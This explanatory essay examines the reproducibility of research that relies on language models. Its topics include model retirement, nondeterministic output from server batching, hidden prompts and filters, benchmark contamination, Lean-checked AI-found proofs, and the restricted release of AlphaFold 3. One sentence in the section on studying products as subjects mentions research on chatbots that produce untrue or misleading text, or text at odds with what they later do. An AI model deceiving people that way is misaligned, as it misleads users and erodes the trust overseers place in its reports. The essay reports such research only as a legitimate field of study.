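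Dong and colleagues measured how much published work this affects in one field. Their 74,029 papers are nearly everything that the ACL Anthology, the main archive for natural language processing, published between 2018 and 24 June 2026. They instructed a model, Gemma, to read each paper, list only the models that its authors had run themselves, and copy out a passage as evidence for each. A paper that only cites GPT-4 should not count as using it. A hand check of models on Gemma's lists found 94.6% accuracy, but it can't show how many models Gemma missed. The team then matched the proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to their shutdown dates.

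That left 20,575 papers that used at least one such model. Of these, 14,723 (71.6%) used a version that the provider had since deprecated, though a deprecated model may still work for months. Another count found that 7,067 papers (34.3%) used at least one version that the provider had already shut down. In 1,348 papers (6.6%), every one of these models was gone. The numbers have probably grown since June, because OpenAI had scheduled another large group of shutdowns for 23 October, including the last snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

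Such losses are hard to trace because only 14.0% of the 56,359 mentions of proprietary models name an exact snapshot. When a paper said just "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues gave it the dates of the whole family, reasoning that providers usually discontinue a model line all at once. Their own list of dates doesn't support this very well, since OpenAI shut down the first GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot in September 2024, two years before the date it set for the last. The 34.3% is therefore an estimate, and it may be too high if some of the papers included used a version that was still running in June. It may also be too low, because more than a quarter of the mentions could not be dated, which is why Dong and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

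A provider can't retire a model that someone else has downloaded and kept. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record when and where they downloaded the model and, if possible, to store it themselves. But a stored copy only helps people who have the hardware to run it, which seems to depend on money. Dong and colleagues compared countries' GDP per person with the models their researchers used in each year. In 2025, a country where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher had, on average, 31.6% higher GDP per person. For older and smaller models such as Google's BERT, a share ten points higher went with 26% lower GDP per person. The link was weakest for proprietary models, and clear only in 2024.

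These are correlations across a few dozen countries, and they don't establish that open models make a country rich. The likelier explanation is that running a good open-weight model takes expensive processors, while a researcher can use a paid service from any laptop. Open weights let anyone re-run a study in principle, but in practice laboratories in richer countries are better placed to do it.

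### What happened when a team tried

Angermeir and colleagues tried to re-run studies from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. They started with 85 studies, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team attempted all 18, but only five would run. They reproduced two of the five only in part and could not reproduce the other three.

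Dong and colleagues cite this result as none of 85 studies being fully reproducible, which makes it sound as if the team tested all 85, although most never reached the testing stage.

Angermeir and colleagues repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, with a limit of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figure fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results. One study, on translating computer programs from one language to another, had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully. It didn't specify which snapshot of the model was used, so the team chose the one from June 2023. In 15 runs, its success rate never exceeded 56%.

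A study on finding security flaws did better, and the team counted about two-thirds of its figures as reproduced. But in one set-up, precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) varied between 50% and 82% from run to run. The published figure of 75.2% falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would. The team says to treat this success with caution.

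Model retirement was a much smaller obstacle than one might expect. Of the 85 studies, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had material too incomplete to use. Eight didn't name the model. Among the 18 that the team attempted, the most common problems were missing files and unrecorded versions of supporting software. At least four depended on a model that OpenAI had retired. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in a review of 640 papers. Researchers who lose their scripts would have the same trouble with an open-weight model. But a colleague can sometimes rewrite a missing script from the description in the paper, and nobody can recreate a retired model that way.

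### Why the same model can give different answers

Language models normally pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A researcher who wants repeatable results can turn this off, usually by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. Even then, the same text often gets different answers because of rounding in the model's calculations.

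Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of digits. In double precision, a common format that keeps about 16 decimal digits, the numbers just above 10¹⁶ that a computer can store are 2 apart. It has no way to store 10¹⁶ + 1, so it rounds the result back to 10¹⁶. This means that the order of a calculation can change the answer:

- (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Language models usually run in much coarser formats. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to make the total round up to 1.008 when it is added to 1. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small on its own to make it round up.

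On a hosted model, the order in which numbers are added depends partly on how busy the server is. To save time, the provider's software processes requests from several customers together in a batch. It also splits long sums into pieces so that different parts of the chip can work on them at once, and the batch size affects how it splits them. The order can change the result because the chip rounds after each addition. For example, the true total of 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1 is 2. In double precision, adding them from left to right gives 1, while adding the first two and the last two separately, then combining the results, gives 0.

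- Adding them from left to right gives 1.
- Adding the first two, adding the last two, and then combining the results gives 0.
- Adding the first and third, adding the second and fourth, and then combining the results gives 2.

The software may split a sum into more pieces when few other customers are using the server, to keep the whole chip busy. The political scientist can therefore send the same speech twice and have the server add the same numbers in a different order, just because other people sent more requests the second time.

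The same prompt can get different answers from the same model mainly because the load on the server keeps changing, and with it the batch size, the number of requests processed together, according to a passage Willison quotes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Engineers had tended to blame the graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of things at once and might finish them in any order. The same article points out that this can't be the full explanation, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. *Detent* (2026) gives the example of FlashAttention-3, a program for one of the main steps in a language model, where the number of pieces each sum is split into depends on the batch. Some models also send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, and according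 to *DiFR* (2025), the choice of parts can depend on what other customers' texts are in the batch.

These differences are tiny, but they matter when two words are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

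Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models with sampling switched off, in twelve set-ups that differed only in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. Results varied most for a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, but on a test that small, a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

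Annotation is probably less exposed to this when the model answers with one word, because a small difference has no long text in which to grow. A label should change only when the model gives two labels nearly equal probability, and human coders would likely disagree about those speeches too. Letting the model reason at length before it picks a label raises the risk again.

### Making the answers repeatable

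A researcher who downloads the weights can be sure the model stays the same, but a colleague with different GPUs may still get different answers from it. With open weights, someone who runs the model on her own machine can fix the batch size, record the type of GPU and the software versions, and publish them all. Customers of a hosted model can't do this, because providers rarely if ever disclose such details, as Michaelov and colleagues point out. People who use an open-weight model on somebody else's server can't either, unless the host lets them control these settings.

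Yuan and colleagues suggest doing the arithmetic in a 32-bit format, which rounds far less. In their tests, this reduced the 9.15-point variation to zero and other variation to nearly zero. Their software stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Using 32-bit arithmetic doesn't guarantee identical answers, because it still involves some rounding, but it makes a changed word much rarer.

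Since 2025, engineers have also worked on batch-invariant computation, which makes software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. One test produced 18 different outputs over 50 trials in the normal mode, but every test produced only one output in the deterministic mode.

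The technique is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to do each sum. In an experiment in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the eleven requests a server was handling needed a repeatable answer, but it forced the whole batch into the slower method and cut the server's output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why companies have mostly kept the technique for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) also measured a slowdown in every type of operation. It proposes padding the batch to keep it the same shape instead, so that the ordinary fast programs always add numbers in the same order.

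The slowdown from making a model's output repeatable seems to be shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes batch-invariant programs the company built for the model and calls their overhead negligible when the model generates text. *Detent* (November 2026) reports close to normal speed. The method doesn't require open weights, so OpenAI or Anthropic could offer scientists a repeatable mode, perhaps at a higher price. But *DiFR* notes that batch-invariant programs give identical results only when the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same.

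A cheaper option is to stop expecting identical output. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers who can afford it leave sampling on, run the experiment several times, and report the average with error bars. This is probably the best use of the political scientist's money. If five runs give nearly the same difference between the parties, it doesn't matter that a few speeches' labels change between runs.

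### How much is lost when nobody can re-run a study

The simplest protection against a model's retirement is to save everything it wrote. If the political scientist publishes all 50,000 answers, readers can recount them, read any they doubt and compare them with their own judgement, even after the provider has shut the model down. Dong and colleagues include this among the options in a checklist for authors. Saving text costs almost nothing, so researchers have little excuse not to do it unless the answers contain confidential material.

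Saved answers let readers check what researchers did, but not how the model would have answered a different question. The dispute over GPT-4 illustrates this. Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and the models' replies, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see that GPT-4 had listed the possible divisors of 19,997 and then declared the number prime without dividing by any of them. But the replies covered only primes. To find out whether the model was guessing, Narayanan and Kapoor needed the snapshots themselves so that they could ask about composite numbers.

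Providers could help by keeping the weights of retired models, since a model can't be run again once its weights are deleted. Anthropic published commitments on model deprecation and preservation in 2025. But researchers can't use archived weights to re-run a study until the company agrees to run the model, and it has a reason to refuse, because the cost of keeping models available grows with the number of models. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let users choose an exact version, promise access to old versions for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that they are keeping the promise. They know of no provider that does all this.

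OpenAI promised researchers continued access to Codex, but when Angermeir and colleagues tried to re-run a study that relied mostly on it, they could no longer use the model. A company also can't guarantee access if a government intervenes, and in June 2026 the US government had access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended. A more useful commitment might work like scientists' access to tax records, where they apply, explain what they want to check, and run the analysis under supervision. Providers could do this for a few widely used snapshots without serving every old model to the public.

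A more basic objection is that re-execution was never the important test. If the model labels every angry text about a president as a moral judgement, running it again will produce the same wrong labels. A colleague who tests the same claim on another parliament's speeches, with another model and new human coders, learns much more about political parties. Scientists seem to move on to new models quickly in any case. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through the papers that cite them. Use of the models released in 2019 peaked about four years later, and use of those released in 2023 after a year and a half. The year of release predicted this better than openness did. So even when a model stays available, researchers soon stop using it. (Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini, a proprietary model, to sort the citations, and nobody will be able to re-execute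 that step once OpenAI retires it.)

For claims about the world, this objection is mostly right. The political scientist's finding shouldn't depend on one snapshot, and if it does, that is a reason to doubt it. But old results don't always set a minimum for newer models. Angermeir and colleagues found that in two of their five studies, the model they used did worse than the published figures on some tasks.

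The objection is much weaker when the claim is about a model. If someone reports that the March 2023 GPT-4 refused certain questions, testing a different model doesn't check the claim.

Researchers also re-run the original study to find out why a replication failed. AI Snake Oil argued in the case of Codex that if a newer model gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the models differ or the original paper was wrong. This has already happened with the program-translation study, which reported 79.9%, while Angermeir and colleagues got at most 56%. GPT-4 may have changed, or the original authors may have made a mistake, but it is very hard to find out which because they never recorded the snapshot they used.

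## What can be concluded from a model nobody outside can inspect

Suppose the program-translation study had recorded its snapshot, and OpenAI still ran it. A colleague could repeat the test, but couldn't be sure whether the language model alone had translated the programs, or the model together with other software on OpenAI's servers. How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Michaelov and colleagues have worked this out in the most detail, for claims about models that should hold beyond a single occasion, such as "this model can translate Python". Changing versions threaten all such claims, but two other problems would remain even if a provider never changed anything.

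### Which part of the system gave the answer

Michaelov and colleagues use the name "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which part of a system produced a result. A hosted model's answer comes from something like this:

answer = filter( pick( model( hidden prompt + question ) ) )

The researcher writes the question and reads the answer, but can't see the steps in between, which may include searching the web or using a calculator.

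Suppose a team gives a proprietary service 500 long multiplications and it gets 98% of them right. The team can't conclude from this that the language model has learned to multiply, because the provider may have connected it to a calculator without saying so. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a system connected to a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model did alone. If the provider has connected one here, the calculator produced most of the correct answers, and the conclusion would be wrong even though the team measured everything correctly.

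Hidden prompts can mislead researchers more subtly, because language models are extremely sensitive to small differences in wording. A sentence that the provider puts before every question can change the answers a lot. If one chatbot gives shorter, blunter replies than another, its provider may simply have asked for brevity. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's system prompt, and Michaelov and colleagues know of few other providers that publish any. Filters cause a similar problem, because a researcher who counts refusals can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter that deleted the model's answer.

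The same weights produce different text depending on how the software picks tokens. It may draw only from the few most likely tokens, for example, or keep several partial sentences going and choose the best at the end. Providers generally don't state which method they use.

Only the provider of a proprietary model can let researchers study it apart from the prompts and filters around it, either by offering the bare language model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, or by letting customers set up the whole system themselves. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it alone, then add a prompt or a filter to see what difference it makes. Researchers without such access can still make narrower claims, such as "This service, in this week, got 98% of our multiplications right," which is true whatever is inside the service. Michaelov and colleagues accept evaluations and comparisons of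 whole products, provided that the version is fixed and nobody draws conclusions about why one product does better.

### What the text leaves out

The other problem is that text shows very little of what a model computed. Michaelov and colleagues call this the information restriction problem. It is easiest to see in tests of grammar, which usually compare the probabilities of two sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

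P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A linguist might compare the probabilities a model assigns to "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A model that has learned English agreement should assign the first a higher probability, even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before the verb. The linguist runs a few hundred such pairs and counts how often the grammatical sentence gets the higher probability.

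This requires probabilities for sentences that the linguist wrote, including ungrammatical ones that the model would hardly ever produce. With a chatbot, she can only show it both sentences and ask which is grammatical, which is a different test. Many children speak correctly long before they can answer questions about grammar, and the same may be true of a small language model. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that the question format favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Since proprietary models are often both, a linguist who switches to the question format to include them will tend to overestimate them relative to open ones.

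A medical model may answer "pneumonia" when it gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, but also when it gives pneumonia 40% and a blood clot 38%. A doctor would want to know which it was. Some APIs return the probability of the model's answer, but a doctor who is more worried about the blood clot would need the probability of that diagnosis, which the model didn't give as its answer.

Free text is also hard to score. Two correct answers may share hardly any words, so researchers use programs that measure overlap, a second language model as judge, or human graders. All of these make mistakes, so the score reflects both the model's errors and the scorer's. The political scientist mostly avoids this problem because she allows the model only a few labels and can compare them directly with the labels people chose.

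### Six kinds of conclusion

Michaelov and colleagues judge closed models against six goals a researcher might have. They strictly define a closed model as one that takes in text and gives out text, like ChatGPT in a browser, though they think the extras an API offers rarely solve the problems. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Goal | Example | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
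|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | A chatbot rated one job application lower under another name | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable solution | A proof or a script that others can test | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | How many exam questions a model answers correctly | Only in principle, if the version is fixed | Yes |
| Comparison | Model A translates better than model B | Only in principle, if credit assignment is solved too | Yes |
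| Explaining behaviour from the answers | A model fails at sums because it misreads long numbers | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explaining behaviour from the inside | These internal numbers cause the failure | No | Sometimes, but it may take training data or training code |

In practice, "only in principle" means no, since Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that meets the conditions. The table is a little more lenient than their argument, which also treats credit assignment as a threat to evaluation. The difference seems to depend on whether the claim is about the language model or the product. A fixed version is enough to score the product on an exam, but scoring the language model inside it requires excluding the effects of the product's other parts.

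The last row covers mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Michaelov and colleagues know of no proprietary provider that shows these calculations to customers. For widely used open-weight models, the publicly available services NDIF in the United States and eDIF in Europe give free access to internal states, so researchers can study them without powerful hardware of their own.

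A proprietary model can provide a useful existence proof. If it translates a language well, that quality of translation is possible, and developers of open models can measure how far they have to go. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed system as an upper baseline of this kind, as machine translation researchers have long used Google Translate. However, the baseline may change over time.

The table has no row for the political scientist because her claim is about parties, not the model. Her validation sample measures the errors of the whole system, including the hidden prompt. The strict verdicts would therefore apply to her only if she made claims about the model, such as that GPT-5 understands political rhetoric.

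### Test questions in the training data

Most claims about what a model can do rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Contamination makes a score partly a measure of memory. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions, and gets a share a of the others right. Its score is then

s = c + (1 − c) × a

Suppose a model would answer 70% of new questions correctly but has memorised a fifth of the test. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, which beats a rival that scores 74% without having memorised any of the test, though the rival would do better on new questions. Outside readers see only the scores. Without the training data, they can't work out how much of the test each model has memorised, so they can't tell which model is better.

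Many benchmarks are posted on the web with their answers, and developers collect them with the rest of their training data. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues studied the route Rogers warned about, in which researchers give a company the questions by testing its model. They reviewed 255 papers and found that, taking OpenAI's data policy into account, researchers had given GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks in the first year after release. OpenAI may never have trained on most of these examples, but only the company can know whether it did.

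A developer can search its training data for test questions and remove them, but when the data are private, readers have to trust that the search was thorough. A thorough search is hard to do. For example, a search for the English wording would miss a test that the model had seen in translation, a problem raised in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, which Michaelov and colleagues cite. When the training data are public, anyone can search again with a better method.

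Fresh questions avoid the problem, but a question may no longer be fresh once a researcher has sent it to a hosted service. An unsolved mathematical problem is about as fresh as a question can be, because nobody has written down the answer.

### Results that people can check without the model

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, as Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It runs to 17 million lines, so nobody is going to read it all. The next day the people who maintain Lean and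 Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that it was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it themselves and obtained the same raw proof file.
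3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the raw file. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

None of this requires looking inside Claude or even having access to it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, did use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run checks on all 175,187 modules of the proof. The verdict comes from the checking programs, which anyone can run without Claude, so the check isn't circular.

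The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an even clearer case, because outsiders can't use the model that found it at all. The hypothesis concerns a problem called 3-SAT, in which you get a list of conditions on n on-off switches, each involving three switches, and must decide whether some setting satisfies them all. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis, from 1999, was that for some fixed δ above zero, the time every method needs must grow at least as fast as 2^(δn). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this by presenting a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude research model found the method, and the proof is also in Lean.

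Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) explains that Lean guarantees a proof leads to the theorem written in the file, but a person still has to check that this is the theorem people care about. Mathlib's vetted statement settled that for the Riemann hypothesis. For 3-SAT, Anthropic supplied its own statement, in a file it kept short so that people could read it. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, has since read it, along with OpenAI's statement for a separate refutation that OpenAI's model found.

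As Novaknown reported in its headline, other copies of Claude reviewed Anthropic's Lean proof. If that were the only check, readers would again have to trust the company, but the Lean checker is an ordinary program whose result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Outsiders have also improved on the companies' work. Both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo pointed out that the step between them was informal, and in November he reported machine checks that close the gap.

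Outsiders can also discover things about the result that its publishers didn't mention. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used only OpenAI's paper and some arithmetic to work out that the algorithm just tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size, so the algorithm refutes the hypothesis without speeding up any real calculation. Access to OpenAI's model would not have helped with this analysis.

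### What a correct proof leaves open

Anthropic states that Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, in 14 million tokens of output and with no human input. Lean can confirm the algorithm but none of these details. Outsiders don't know what instructions Claude received, how many earlier runs failed, or whether it had special training for such problems. They also can't tell whether the main idea was new or came from something obscure in its training data. The idea's origin doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it could change who deserves the credit.

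People outside the company also don't know how often the model fails. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it, but it raised the proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the failure, but there is no public list of everything its models have tried. If they solved three famous problems, the announcements would look the same whether they had attempted five or five thousand, and a mathematician deciding whether to spend a month's budget on such a model would want to know which.

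This is why Michaelov and colleagues make an exception for checkable solutions only when the paper makes no general claim about the model. Readers can check a proof without access to the model, but the claim that the model can prove hard theorems is an evaluation, with all the usual problems of evaluating a model they can't inspect. The proof does support the weaker claim that an Anthropic system proved one hard theorem, with an unknown amount of help.

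Checking a proof is also different from understanding it. Hexagon, which hosts Anthropic's 3-SAT paper, labels the paper as mostly AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts". Mathematicians will have to work out the rest by reading the proof, and downloading the model's weights wouldn't help them much.

Few sciences have anything like Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. Biologists can test a model's predictions in the laboratory, but each test takes time and money, and one correct prediction doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct.

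### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structures that proteins form with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Isomorphic Labs (2024) said it had "unprecedented accuracy". *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code or the weights. Scientists could instead use a website, but only for non-commercial work, with up to ten predictions a day and a restricted choice of small molecules.

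A biologist could still test a single AlphaFold prediction without access to the model itself. She could enter a protein and a strand of DNA on the website, determine the real structure in the laboratory, and compare it with the prediction. But the paper's main claim was that the method is accurate across many kinds of molecules. To test that, she might want 1,000 predictions, which would take 100 days at ten a day. She also couldn't get a prediction for a new drug candidate that wasn't on the website's list.

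Scientists protested almost at once, emailing one another within an hour to ask how the company could make claims they had no way to test, according to Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist in San Francisco quoted in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in a letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that the website's limits kept scientists from verifying the paper's broad claims and made it impossible to test predictions for new drug-like molecules, one of its central claims. They thought the paper disclosed only as much as would suit an announcement on a company website. Roland Dunbrack, one of the letter's ten authors, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

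*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal's policy allows exceptions and that editors weigh matters such as biosecurity. In such cases they ask for substitutes such as pseudocode, an outline of a program in ordinary language and symbols. Wankowicz and colleagues had already argued in their letter that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. Even then, if the rebuilt program did worse than the published figures, it would be hard to tell whether the original claims were too high or the copy was poor.

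Biosecurity may not have been DeepMind's reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. In *Why AlphaFold 3 Needs to Be Open Source*, an opinion piece in Undark, the doctoral student Bryce Johnson could not find any statement in which DeepMind gave that reason. The piece quotes Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, on not "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery".

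Johnson also recalls how outsiders came to trust the previous version, AlphaFold 2. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that have never been seen before, but didn't release the software until 2021. So outsiders can test a method without the code if an independent body sets new problems and the developer has to answer all of them. This also deals with contamination, since the answers aren't public yet. Such a test can't show why the method works or let other people build on it, which Wankowicz and colleagues cared about just as much.

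The letter had more than 500 signatures when DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and over 1,000 by the end of May. The companies kept the promise on 11 November 2024, but with conditions. Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reported that anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, and only on request.

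The code now has a more generous licence, but the weights remain restricted. Google DeepMind's download page, *AlphaFold 3*, puts the code under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. Google's request form for the weights, also titled *AlphaFold 3*, still names the older non-commercial licence. Users must get the weights directly from Google, which grants access at its "sole discretion" and aims to respond within two or three working days. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the terms limit both the weights and the model's output to non-commercial work by or for organisations such as universities, charities, news organisations and public bodies. Colleagues can't share a copy of the weights, and the University of Hong Kong's user instructions, *AlphaFold 3*, tell each person to request and download their own.

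Google decides who gets the weights, so the model isn't open-weight in the usual sense. Academics can still check the paper nearly as well as they could with open weights, because they can now run thousands of predictions on molecules they choose. Scientists at drug companies may have the best test cases, but they can't use the weights to check anything for their companies. Outside researchers have built their own version, OpenFold3, which is described in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*.

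### When the product is the subject

Sometimes the closed system is what the researcher wants to study. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether talking to ChatGPT changes people's minds about vaccines. She randomly assigns 1,000 volunteers to discuss either vaccines or something else with ChatGPT, and asks for their opinions on vaccines before and after. Because the assignment was random, a large enough difference between the groups is very likely an effect of the vaccine conversations. She doesn't need to know whether the language model, the hidden prompt or a web search persuaded people, because the public gets all of them together.

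For a researcher studying how people respond to ChatGPT, an open-weight model would be a worse choice because she would learn how they respond to a system that few of them use. The API may be a poor substitute too, since it can leave out the system prompt, the memory of earlier conversations and other parts of the app. Those parts may be what affects people, so a study that tests a model through the API may not support conclusions about ChatGPT's users.

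Michaelov and colleagues compare such work with research on how people use Google Translate and on its gender bias, which was done even though nobody outside Google could inspect the system. They also include studies of deception, in which a chatbot produces text that is untrue, misleading or at odds with what it later does. One clear case of harm in a product with hundreds of millions of users can be worth publishing even if nobody can explain it, much as doctors report a dangerous side effect before they know how the drug causes it.

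They still want authors to justify the choice, for example by showing that the product is among the most widely used. That seems reasonable, since popularity is a good reason to study a product, even though it is a bad reason to choose a measuring instrument.

The psychologist's result is also narrower than its headline is likely to suggest. She has measured the effect of one product on the kind of people who volunteered, during the weeks of her experiment. To claim that language models in general are persuasive, she would need to test several. To find out what made the conversations persuasive, she would need to vary the parts of the system separately, which she can do with an open-weight model and her own system prompt. She could run both experiments, using ChatGPT to measure the effect on the public and the open model to look for its cause.

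## What open weights still leave hidden

A psychologist can change an open model's system prompt and see what happens, but she can't tell from the weights where the model learned to argue about vaccines. The weights are the end product of training and don't include a list of the training texts or a record of which answers people later rewarded. Marcus points out in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that people can adapt an open-weight model but can't rebuild it.

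Most models that now count as open also have large gaps in what is disclosed about them, which complicates the case for open models.

### What developers keep back

| What the developer keeps back | What outsiders then can't find out |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model had seen the test material, and which texts taught it a habit |
| Filtering rules and code | Whether the model is ignorant of something because the web is, or because the developer deleted it |
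| Fine-tuning data, and the version before fine-tuning | Whether a behaviour comes from the general training text or from what the company added later |
| Intermediate versions | When during training an ability appeared |
| Permission to pass on modified copies | Whether a colleague's altered model behaves as reported |

The filtering of training data is easy to overlook. A developer who deletes every web page containing a racial slur removes a lot of abuse, but also court reports, history and the writing of people who use the word about themselves. If the political scientist later finds that the model mislabels speeches about racism, she can measure the error on her validation sample but can't tell whether the filter caused it.

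Qwen, the open-weight family that researchers choose most often, has several of these gaps. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B* entry, Alibaba released the weights of this March 2025 reasoning model under Apache 2.0 but documented neither the original training data nor the fine-tuning data, and published little code. The index's *Qwen-Coder* entry, on a later programming model, reports that Alibaba also did not release the version from before fine-tuning, so outsiders can't compare it with the fine-tuned model.

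Alibaba describes its training data in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the company as listing code, science, books and text in many languages, some of it extracted from PDF-like documents, plus trillions of tokens generated by earlier Qwen models. This is useful background, but nobody can use it to check whether the data include a particular speech or exam question.

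Licences block fewer scientific questions. Under the Llama 4 licence, as *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) summarises it, companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and anyone who distributes a model built from Llama must start its name with "Llama". A university laboratory can work within those terms, but a missing licence causes more trouble. Of the models sampled in *open source ai discovery*, 28% had one of the two most common open source licences, Apache 2.0 or MIT, and 58% had a licence listed as "unknown". A researcher who modifies a model with an unknown licence has no clear permission to publish the modified version, so colleagues may have to rely on the description in the paper. Terms can also differ within a model family. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but attached limits to the licence of its Max model, according to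 eWeek.

### Open in name

Companies can get credit for openness while disclosing very little about how they trained a model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, call this open-washing and compare it to fair trade coffee, where multinationals adopted and then weakened a standard that small producers had fought for.

Researchers examined 40 text generators and 6 image generators whose makers called them open, and judged each on 14 points, including data, code, documentation and licence. On each point, a system scored 1 if it was open, 0.5 if partly open and 0 if closed.

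Their worked example compares BLOOMZ, the chat version of the BLOOM model that Spirling recommended, with Meta's Llama 2. BLOOMZ's developers published the training code, documented the data in detail and wrote several peer-reviewed papers, including one on the model's carbon footprint. Meta also called its model "open source". It gave the weights to people who filled in a form, published scripts for running the model but not for training it, and described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". For fine-tuning, it used more than a million human judgements of which of two answers was better, and it kept them private.

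The most open text generators in the survey were OLMo Instruct, BLOOMZ and AmberChat. Roughly the bottom third offered little besides weights, and Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low. Almost half of the text generators would count as open if downloadable weights were enough, but only a handful would if the test were openness about fine-tuning.

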